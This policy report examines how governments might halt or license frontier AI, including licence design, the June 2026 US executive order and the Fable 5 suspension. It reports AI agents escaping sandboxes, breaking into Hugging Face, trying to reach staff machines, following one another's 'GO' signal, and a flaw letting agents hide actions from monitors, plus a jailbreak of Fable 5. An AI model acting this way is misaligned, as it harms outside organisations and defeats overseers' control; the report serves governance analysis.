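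Deployment rules would also need to cover internal use. When OpenAI replayed sessions in which a long-running model had misbehaved while working for OpenAI staff, improved monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It still missed some, all of which OpenAI judged to be of low severity. In one missed session, the model had tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines.

It is less certain that containment can keep up with stronger models. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its strengthened defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and says it found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has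 fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so its defences would improve as attacks do. Advocates of a halt would answer that this means trusting one poorly understood system to guard another. In a personal piece for Planned Obsolescence, one of the July investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

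### Punishing conduct

Sam Raus, a writing fellow at the commentary organisation Young Voices, thinks existing law can handle such cases. If an AI system commits fraud or hacks a network, the authorities should enforce the laws against those crimes, and legislators should fill any gaps with narrow rules. In his view, the law should address what AI does, "not how intelligent it becomes". He would respond to the Hugging Face attack by giving businesses better access to AI for defence.

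This approach needs no forecast about future models, and it applies to any break-in, whatever tool the intruder used. It works less well when the intruder is not a person, because criminal laws against hacking generally require intent, and OpenAI says that no human directed its agents' actions in July. A victim could sue the developer for negligence instead, and the prospect of large damages would give companies a reason to secure their sandboxes.

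A lawsuit requires a victim who knows about the harm. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed anything. They learned of the break-ins only because a disclosure by OpenAI had prompted Anthropic to search its records. Punishing conduct therefore depends on a duty to keep records of tests and report what they show. It also assumes that a court can still impose a penalty and a company can still pay it, which advocates of a halt deny for the worst case.

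### The benefits a halt would delay

A reply to Miotti in Persuasion argues that people who fear AI count only its risks. A model that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine quickly, perhaps even a universal one. Advanced AI might also help humanity deflect an asteroid or limit climate change. Blocking it could therefore remove the best protection against other disasters.

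How much is lost depends on what the law stops. Miotti wants to ban superintelligence and let AI for science, defence and business continue. Raus replies that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving at all. He would be right if better research assistants could be built only through the general training that might also lead to superintelligence. Pre-training does not sort a model's knowledge into safe and unsafe uses, so regulators would struggle to allow better assistants while preventing superintelligence.

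The disagreement is about whether a halt would reduce the risk of human extinction enough to outweigh the lives lost to delayed progress. Suppose a ten-year halt delayed treatments that would have saved a million lives a year, so that 10 million people died. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 800.

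The argument for a halt is persuasive because many people who doubt the danger would still hesitate to put its probability below one in 800. But the same calculation can justify almost any restriction if the possible harm is terrible enough, and nobody has data for estimating the probability. A halt might also fail to reduce the risk at all if it only moved development somewhere less careful. And if AI would have prevented other catastrophes, as the reply to Miotti suggests, losing that protection also counts against a halt.

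### An ill-defined danger

Raus points out that superintelligence has no agreed technical, scientific or legal definition. The reply in Persuasion goes further and treats intelligence as a subjective judgement, like beauty. It draws on the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have several intelligences, including linguistic, musical and spatial ones. A machine that passes a bar examination has shown it can recall the law, which is only part of a lawyer's work.

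This is a serious objection to a statute that bans superintelligence by name, because a developer needs to know when it is about to commit an offence. It is a much weaker objection to controlling training, because a law can refer to the amount of computation or to a specific ability without ranking anyone's intelligence. The damage to Hugging Face, for example, did not depend on whether the agents were cleverer than its engineers, and a law could refer directly to the ability to break into a well-defended network.

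The reply also denies that AI systems could improve themselves without limit, because nearly every real process eventually levels off. That may be so, but the plateau could be well above human ability, so it would reassure lawmakers only if they knew roughly where it was. Chess programs, for example, passed the best human players in the 1990s and kept getting stronger for decades.

The reply calls it preposterous that machines would form goals of their own and decide to exterminate people. The 2026 incidents give this scepticism some support, since Anthropic found no sign in any of its six runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. But the models could cause harm without such a goal, because breaking into a real company served the task they had been given. In July, some of OpenAI's agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent had decided against running unauthorised code at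 Hugging Face, but went ahead when another posted the word "GO".

The reply also says the written reasoning that chatbots now display is reassuring because it lets users inspect their deliberations. Reading this reasoning did help both companies reconstruct what had happened. But it works as a safeguard only if somebody reads it in time and the model writes down what actually drives its behaviour.

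### If language models cannot get there

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence by scaling. He thinks they lack an adequate understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well, so researchers will need a different architecture. If he is right, a ban might be unnecessary, depending on what it covers.

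| What the law bans | If scaled language models can reach superintelligence | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It blocks the result, provided that inspectors can recognise it in time | It costs little beyond inspections, and still applies if another architecture succeeds |
| Larger training runs | It blocks this route, and gives up the benefits of larger models | It gives up the same benefits and does not block a route that needs less computation |

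If LeCun is right about the limits of current AI designs, a ban on superintelligence would impose little burden. It would be unnecessary only if no architecture could ever succeed, which LeCun does not claim. The burden would stay small only with careful enforcement. Nervous officials might stop ordinary models well short of the line, which would make the ban a heavy burden even though nobody was close to breaking it.

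If LeCun is right about the limits of language models, a ban on larger training runs would be a poor choice, because it would give up useful products to prevent something they could not become. Those products might still be dangerous for other reasons. Language models broke into real companies in 2026, and more capable ones could do more damage whether or not LeCun is right.

Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and make it illegal to publish more powerful and efficient AI algorithms. *Why a research ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a single 2017 paper, which introduced the transformer, made the present generation of models practical. Another such discovery might let people train dangerous systems on consumer hardware, where limits on large training runs would not catch them. The page suggests that a ban would deter perhaps 99.9%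 of people and nearly all corporations, but offers no evidence for the figure. Nobody knows how many more discoveries are needed, and the page allows that it could be one or five.

Such a ban would reach much further than a rule on data centres. Governments would have to police what scientists write, and they would also restrict more efficient algorithms that make harmless products cheaper. The proposal makes sense if a single discovery could let anyone build superintelligence. It is very hard to justify on the evidence of 2026, when the harm came from large, expensive models inside two well-known companies.

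### When rules on deployment are insufficient

Rules on deployment are not enough if a model can do serious harm before anyone releases it, or if someone can steal its weights. The July breach met the first condition, so lawmakers can justify controls on training, testing and internal use without believing in superintelligence. The risk of theft justifies security standards that apply as soon as a developer has weights worth stealing.

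The case for stopping training, and not just deployment, depends on three more claims. The first is that further scaling will lead to systems that could overpower their makers, whether through language models alone or through whatever developers build on them. The second is that containment and monitoring will fail to keep pace, even when the law requires them. The third is that the first serious failure will be irreversible. If it could be reversed, a regulator could let training continue and tighten the rules after an accident, as regulators of medicines and aircraft do.

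Evidence could settle the premise about containment sooner than the others. By late October 2026, no outside body had confirmed that OpenAI's repairs worked. If independent teams keep escaping from sandboxes that developers have seriously tried to seal, permission to train a more capable model becomes hard to defend. If the teams stop succeeding as the models improve, a regulator could approve training runs one at a time, given proof that the containment holds.

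## Designing a licence for frontier AI

A regulator could license training runs or releases one at a time. The protection this gave the public would depend on the licence's details. An imaginary model called Heron illustrates the effects of each choice. Its developer plans to train it with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spends $3 billion a year on AI research and earns $2 billion a year from AI products. It also plans a cheaper model, Heron Mini, which will be trained partly on text generated by Heron.

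### From Altman's testimony to OpenAI's blueprint

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. He suggested requirements for both development and release. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that copies of a model spread quickly, so rules that apply only after harm come too late. Among other measures, they suggested licensing the release of frontier models and potentially their development.

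Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing system for advanced models that September. Their subsequent bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), forbids a developer to release an advanced system without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The developer must give the department what it asks for, which may include the model's code, training data and weights. But the bill does not create a licence, because a developer that complies could release its model even after an alarming report. The minimum fine is also modest for Heron's developer, which earns about $5.5 million a day.

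*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, goes much further. It proposes separate licences for training a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, running a large data centre and building applications on a licensed model. The regulator could also punish developers whose systems have certain forbidden abilities, whatever their size. One such ability is improving or developing other AI systems. Amodei says that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, so a strict reading of this ban would outlaw the way those companies now work.

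Amodei wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release, but developers would not need permission to train a model. The comparison with aviation arguably supports a stricter rule, because an aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before a prototype's first test flight.

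OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 is the framework reviewed earlier, in which CAISI tests models but cannot block them. Three years after Altman asked for licences, his company proposed that developers should keep the final decision on release. They would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded. OpenAI wanted several sources of expertise and no "single institutional gatekeeper". The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that keeping out a government censor has value, but points out that the design also removes the only binding way to stop a release.

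| Proposal | Permission to train | Permission to release |
|---|---|---|
| Altman (2023) | Required above a level of capability | Required above a level of capability |
| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Possibly required | Required, in the licensing version |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (2025) | Not required | The developer must take part in testing, but need not pass |
| ControlAI | Required above 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate licence, but applications need one |
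| Amodei (June 2026) | Not required | The government can block or reverse release |
| OpenAI (June 2026) | Not required | The developer must allow time for testing, but need not pass |

State legislatures have so far preferred the milder of these options. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals made little progress, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

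### What triggers the licence

A government could require a licence for the computers, the training or the release. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how the three licences could be combined. If Heron's developer rents its computing power, the cloud company would first need a licence for the data centre. The developer would then need one licence to train Heron there and another to offer it to customers. Separate licences give regulators several chances to find a problem, but the developer may have to wait for each one.

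A single licence at release could instead require evidence that the developer had trained Heron securely. That would be simpler, but a refusal would come too late if someone had already stolen the weights. A release licence would also miss internal use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If a licence used that definition, Heron's developer could run it inside the company for a year without applying.

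Most proposals identify large models by their training computation. Heron is well above ControlAI's threshold, but Heron Mini is harder to classify. Suppose Heron Mini's pre-training takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its fine-tuning another 1.5 × 10²⁴, while Heron uses 10²⁴ FLOP to write Heron Mini's training text. The total is 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the computation for that text and 1.05 × 10²⁵ with it. Heron Mini therefore needs a licence only if the law counts the computation used to generate its training data.

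*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises this question and others, including whether a developer should count a failed run twice if it restarts from a saved copy, and whether a model that keeps learning after release is still in training. A legislature could answer each question, but developers would have a reason to keep models just under the threshold, and inspectors would spend time checking their compute calculations. Small models can also be highly capable. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, although its training almost certainly used less than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a vetoed California bill.

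Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. He moved to OpenAI in 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now works for a company the law would cover.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay combines the two approaches, since it applies only to developers that pass both a computation threshold and a financial one. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that the law might then use a threshold based on abilities, which would target the danger directly. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it.

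A financial threshold also partly addresses the complaint that licences protect large firms from competition. Suppose an application costs $20 million in staff, tests and legal advice. That is less than 1% of what Heron's developer spends on research, but a fifth of a rival's $100 million budget. Anthropic's rule would exempt the rival unless it earned more than $500 million a year from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that a startup still faces a "tollbooth" when it tries to join the leading companies. A public fund could pay for a first application, though it would not shorten the wait.

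ControlAI would require a licence for data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of 100 Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than three years. The rule would make it harder to split a large run between small sites, but it would also cover many universities and companies that could not train a frontier model alone.

### The application

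Heron does not yet exist when its developer applies to start training, so the regulator cannot test how it will behave. The regulator can examine the company's security, its earlier models and its plans for stopping the run. ControlAI would ask applicants for a plan to reduce risks, including a procedure for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Smith would have developers evaluate the model at regular intervals during training. A training licence could therefore permit the run up to a certain point and require new evidence before it continued.

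A company can include much more in its application for release. Anthropic's framework requires a company to describe how it tests for the four dangers, publish the results for each significantly more capable model and report on its overall risk every six months. An outside evaluator would receive unredacted versions of these documents, have access to the company's most capable models and be able to question staff.

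The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the government demand a model's weights. Officials who held them could test Heron without relying on the developer, but they would also have to guard a second copy that a foreign intelligence service might steal. Inspectors could instead work on the developer's premises, provided that the developer could not watch what they tested and adjust the model accordingly.

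Developers will want to keep some information out of published documents, often for good reasons. OpenAI's blueprint allows them to withhold material to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that these categories could cover almost anything and that nobody would check the omissions. It suggests that developers give the regulator a complete confidential copy, so an official can compare it with the public one.

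### Who runs the tests

Heron's developer knows the model best, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. Anthropic proposes using independent evaluators with no financial interest in the company. Because developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. The industry could pay them through a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single customer.

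Few such evaluators exist. The Institute for Security and Technology asks why a government should build a private testing industry for about five leading developers when it could test their models itself. Officials already have access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Private testers become more useful as the number of models grows, and a mixture of government and private testing may eventually make sense.

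Critics of licensing doubt that a government agency could do this work competently. Smith, who supports licensing, agrees that the expertise is concentrated in industry and universities. He considers giving the job to the Department of Commerce, which has experience of testing AI and controlling chip exports, or the Department of Energy, which has national laboratories and powerful computers. Either would still have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more. OpenAI proposes faster hiring and competitive salaries, but many recruits would come from the companies they would then judge, and some would hope to return. Requiring them to wait before taking jobs at those companies would reduce the conflict of interest but make recruitment harder.

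The agency's staff shortage also affects what should happen when it misses a deadline. Under OpenAI's blueprint, Heron would go on sale, so testing would protect the public least when the agency was busiest. If Heron had to wait indefinitely, a badly funded agency could halt the whole industry by accident. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests an extension with a fixed limit. The agency might get another 30 days, for example, and then have to give reasons for any further delay.

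### What counts as safe enough

Suppose evaluators ask Heron to break into a simulated bank. It fails in all 500 attempts with its safeguards on, but succeeds in 40 with them switched off. The proposals differ in how they would treat this result.

Under Anthropic's framework, the government could act if the developer or evaluator found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" after accounting for the safeguards. Heron would probably stay on the market, because the safeguards worked. Smith would require the developer to show that the model would behave safely, so the regulator might want evidence that no customer could remove the safeguards. ControlAI would require a safety case, in which the developer would have to explain why Heron would not use its skill at breaking into systems even if a safeguard failed. The burden of proof matters most for a model that is dangerous in principle but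 has behaved well so far.

A regulator could also ask whether Heron adds to the risk from models that people can already use. This would avoid refusing a licence to a model whose abilities are freely available elsewhere. However, a series of models could each pass by adding only a little risk while the total became unacceptable, so the regulator would need to compare each model with a fixed baseline.

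Applicants need to know the standard in advance, whatever it is. Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the American executive order of June 2026 had created a licence in practice and that nobody, including the administration, knew its requirements. If requirements are unwritten, companies cannot prepare evidence to meet them and courts cannot easily tell whether officials applied them fairly.

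### Conditions, including for open weights

A regulator that is unsure about Heron can approve it with conditions. Smith's suggestions include secure facilities, limits on who can reach the weights, checks against sabotage by staff, and monitoring of users' requests and the model's replies. The regulator might also limit Heron to 1,000 business customers at first and bar it from running code by itself, then relax both limits as evidence accumulates.

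Licence conditions work only if the regulator learns of problems in time to act. Anthropic proposes that developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. OpenAI's agents used their message board during the Hugging Face attack for about a week, so a report could have met that deadline and still arrived after the damage was done. The attack might not have counted as a critical safety incident, because Anthropic's definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A licence for Heron could require immediate notice of any attempt to leave a sandbox, with a full report later.

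The health company that wants to build its medical chatbot on Heron would need its own licence under ControlAI's plan. Approval would be automatic unless the company significantly increased the model's capabilities. This spares most customers paperwork, but it leaves medical regulators to deal with the danger that the chatbot will make up doses.

If the developer publishes Heron's weights, it can no longer meet many licence conditions. It can't monitor people who run their own copies, limit how many people do so, or add new safeguards to those copies. A licence that required these things would in effect ban open-weight frontier models, which researchers use to study how AI works and companies use to avoid depending on a few suppliers.

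The regulator could instead test an open-weight model as strangers will use it, with every safeguard removed and some extra training by skilled attackers. If the model still lacked dangerous abilities, the developer could publish it. Heron would fail because it broke into the simulated bank 40 times without safeguards, but a weaker model might pass. This test would not discriminate against openness itself, but it would keep the most capable models closed and so leave the largest developers with less competition.

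### Renewal

Developers update their models often. If Heron changed every month and each change needed a 30-day review, it would be permanently under review. But if updates never needed review, the developer could get approval for a weak model and then improve it. In its blueprint, OpenAI proposes setting thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Anthropic would require new documentation when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors or the developer materially weakens its safeguards.

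A licence could also expire on a fixed date. The company would then have to present new evidence to renew it, whereas under a permanent licence officials would have to notice a problem and start a case. Anthropic favours a yearly certificate of compliance and a yearly review of which developers the law covers. The ten-year term in Jayapal's charter proposal would be very long for this industry. ChatGPT had not yet been released two years before the first licensing hearing in 2023.

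Every review costs the developer money. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Ball says that developers have only a few months after release to earn good margins before rivals catch up. If Heron's lead lasted six months, a 60-day review would use up a third of it. The cost is smaller if all leading developers face the same delay, because a rival's next model would have to wait too, and larger if foreign competitors don't face it.

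### Withdrawal and appeal

Suppose that three months after release, customers find a way to switch off Heron's safeguards. The regulator ControlAI proposes could take away the developer's licence, delete the system and bring criminal charges. Deleting the system would usually be a mistake, because investigators would need the weights to find out what went wrong. Locking the weights away, as OpenAI did after the July attack, would stop the model from being used and preserve the evidence.

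By then hospitals and banks may depend on Heron, which would make officials reluctant to withdraw it. A licence can reduce this problem by listing milder steps in advance, such as closing Heron to new customers, removing its access to other software or moving users back to an earlier model. It could also require the developer to keep that earlier model ready.

Anthropic sets out several ways to restrain the regulator. In one, the agency would have to go to court to stop a model. In another, it could act only on specified failures, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of serious risk, and not on its own view of the danger. That would make it harder for the agency to punish a company for political reasons. But if classified intelligence convinced the agency that Heron was dangerous and the evaluator disagreed, the agency could not act.

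Who has to go to court also matters. Suppose the case takes 90 days. If the agency can act first, Heron stays off the market meanwhile even if the developer is right, whereas if the agency must win first, customers go on using Heron even if it is dangerous. For imminent catastrophes, Anthropic suggests a compromise in the form of an emergency order that takes effect at once and lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it.

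Political favouritism is a serious objection to licensing because a licence gives officials something valuable to grant or refuse. A president could delay a critic's model and speed up a supporter's. Amodei wants safeguards against this, and Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold all models of similar ability to the same standard. Published reasons and quick appeals would help a company prove unequal treatment, but they would help less if the company feared that suing the government would harm its next application.

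### Would licensing work at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They expected the cost of training a given model to keep falling, so a government that wanted to keep powerful AI from criminals would have to watch more and more people. It would also have to stop the spread of models already available. They thought it wiser to strengthen the targets of attacks, for example by fixing vulnerable software and improving filters for malicious email.

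Falling training costs limit how long a licence can be effective. Suppose a model as capable as Heron costs $500 million to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it would cost about $6 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. A licence might still give hospitals, banks and software companies those four years to prepare. Licensing therefore complements the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

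Their argument is also mainly about people who misuse AI. In the incidents of 2026, agents escaped from their sandboxes during tests and training at two large companies that regulators already knew about. A licence could require those companies to seal their sandboxes and prove that their shutdown systems worked, without regulators having to find hidden criminals.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other warning, which is harder to answer, is that if licences leave only a few suppliers, thousands of products will be built on the same models and share their flaws. One successful attack on Heron could then affect all its customers at once. The high cost of training already limits the number of suppliers, and licensing could reduce it further. A regulator could at least consider the effect on competition when it sets its fees and deadlines.

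### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan see spending as more than a convenient trigger because, they argue, much of the danger comes from how a company operates and cannot be seen by examining one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies or quietly abolish a safety committee. It might also combine several models that each look harmless. Heron might be good at planning but know no secret biology, while an older, weaker model at the same company has learned from secret biological data. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone.

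Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Regulators can approve drugs individually because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Frontier AI seems closer to banking in this respect, since the safety of Heron depends on monitoring, security and updates that continue after release. Supervising the company also resolves the puzzle over Heron Mini, because the developer would be responsible for both models.

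The definition still needs care. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law applies to spending on AI intended to match or surpass typical human reasoning, which brings back the problem of defining intelligence. A large company might also claim that it spent most of its budget on something else. And the law would not cover a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training it on a larger model's answers.

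Supervision and licensing are compatible. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, so a legislature could require covered companies only to provide information, or forbid them to operate without a charter. It could also license the company and require separate approval for its most dangerous models.

Some supporters want supervisors to work inside the companies. Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need close supervision"), proposes permanent teams like those American regulators place in large banks. They would attend meetings, read internal documents and order the company to correct failings. They would also run stress tests with secret scenarios, such as an AI system taking control of a power grid. Staff would have to show that they could override the system or shut it down.

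Hughes admits that bank examiners have sometimes identified dangers without acting on them effectively, that some administrations have tried to reduce supervision to a checklist, and that banks can put pressure on examiners. He would move chief examiners to a different company after three years; one American bank regulator sets the limit at five. Rotation makes it harder for examiners to become too friendly with the staff, but it also removes them just as they have learned how the company's systems work, which is a serious drawback where experts are scarce.

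### What a licence can do without proof

No known test can prove that Heron is safe, so a regulator that grants any licences has to rely on weaker evidence and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose developers apply for licences for 40 models, two of which are dangerous. The tests catch a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly fail a safe one 10% of the time. On average, the regulator would refuse 1.8 of the two dangerous models and 3.8 of the 38 safe ones. About two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes, but the chance of it licensing at least one dangerous model would be only 19%.

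These figures assume that each developer applies once. If a developer can make superficial changes and try again, a dangerous model with a 10% chance of passing has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The regulator should require a developer to find and correct the cause of a failure before reapplying. The tests would also catch fewer dangerous models if the models recognised that they were being tested. If the tests caught only half, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of the two dangerous models passed on its first attempt.

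Other parts of the licence depend less on predicting what Heron will do. An inspector can check that its sandbox has no route to the internet, that the shutdown works, that the weights are hard to steal and that someone watches the monitors at night. These safeguards reduce the damage if Heron disobeys, though they don't prove that it will obey. They may be enough to justify approval for harms that a company can detect, stop and repair.

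Regulating AI like aircraft is not enough if the first failure could be irreversible. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may one day resemble weapons-usable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that they might then need stricter measures than he proposes. To prepare for that, a licensing law could let the regulator refuse a whole class of models until the evidence improves. For developers of those models, the refusal would be a prohibition for as long as it lasted.

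## What governments have tried short of a ban

In the summer of 2026, the US government ran something close to a licensing system without a licensing law. The European Union has a law with published rules, but the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California and other US states require developers to publish information but not to get approval before a release.

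### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published it on 5 June as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmark measures how good AI models are at cyber operations, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The designation does not depend on other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

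A developer that joins the framework can ask whether a model still under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days of access before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, but companies argued that this would slow their launches.

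Developers cannot easily train a model to score just below a classified threshold, as they could with a published one. But they also cannot work out for themselves whether the rules apply, which they can do with a FLOP count. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the analyst Bharath Reddy points out that they can only find out by asking the government. He also thinks that a say in who gets early access is valuable enough to persuade companies to take part. The scheme might still have become irrelevant if developers had believed that staying out had no consequences.

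Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. That provision covers only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. Section 5 also provides that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The Commerce Department therefore kept its power to license exports, which it used ten days later, and a developer could not defeat a licence requirement by suing under Section 3(c).

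### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

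American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including customers the order did not cover.

Lawyers call such an order an "is informed" letter, because the department privately informs one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that officials have used these letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use them for AI models and for access to those models. The law is also unsettled on whether answering a question typed by someone abroad counts as an export, as the Harvard Law Review explains.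 Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it, and ended the matter by negotiation.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had lost its newest products because of the Amazon finding, but its claim is specific enough for an outside laboratory to check.

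A more basic disagreement was over how much failure to tolerate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it suspected that no developer could currently prevent all jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the people who used them. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, nobody could release a frontier model.

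The government eased its controls without requiring perfection. On 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports him saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

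Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise and block the Amazon technique. It says the classifier works in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts would also give the company more chances to notice, and it says that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker.

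S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. One department could therefore take a product off the world market on its own judgment.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

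OpenAI complied on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. If Axios is right, officials were choosing who could buy the product. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* adds that the list was not public and that companies could not apply to join it.

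In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, did not reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. It found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest route to a broad release, but argued that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". The administration cleared the wider launch on 8 July.

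### Three critics, one diagnosis

Writers for three think tanks conclude that the voluntary scheme is a licensing system in practice, but they object to different things. The Center for American Progress, which is liberal, published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the libertarian Cato Institute published Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, wrote the third analysis for the Foundation for American Innovation.

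The Center for American Progress sees a danger in giving a president secret and unchecked power. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. They could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, or require changes to a model's political output before allowing its release. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk". The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president.

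Londoño opposes the idea of approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but thinks the present arrangement may be worse. An agency set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons, hear criticism from industry and scientists, and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had only private talks. He wants a statute that covers only significant risks and clearly limits what officials may do.

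Ball's complaint that nobody knows the requirements is partly about money. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to almost the entire world. In a passage that Willison quotes, Ball says nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve the hundred or so companies that the government allows. He still wants developers to be supervised. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he proposes that government-certified auditors check each developer against its own published safety framework. Companies would then know what to prepare for, but they could also write themselves easy frameworks.

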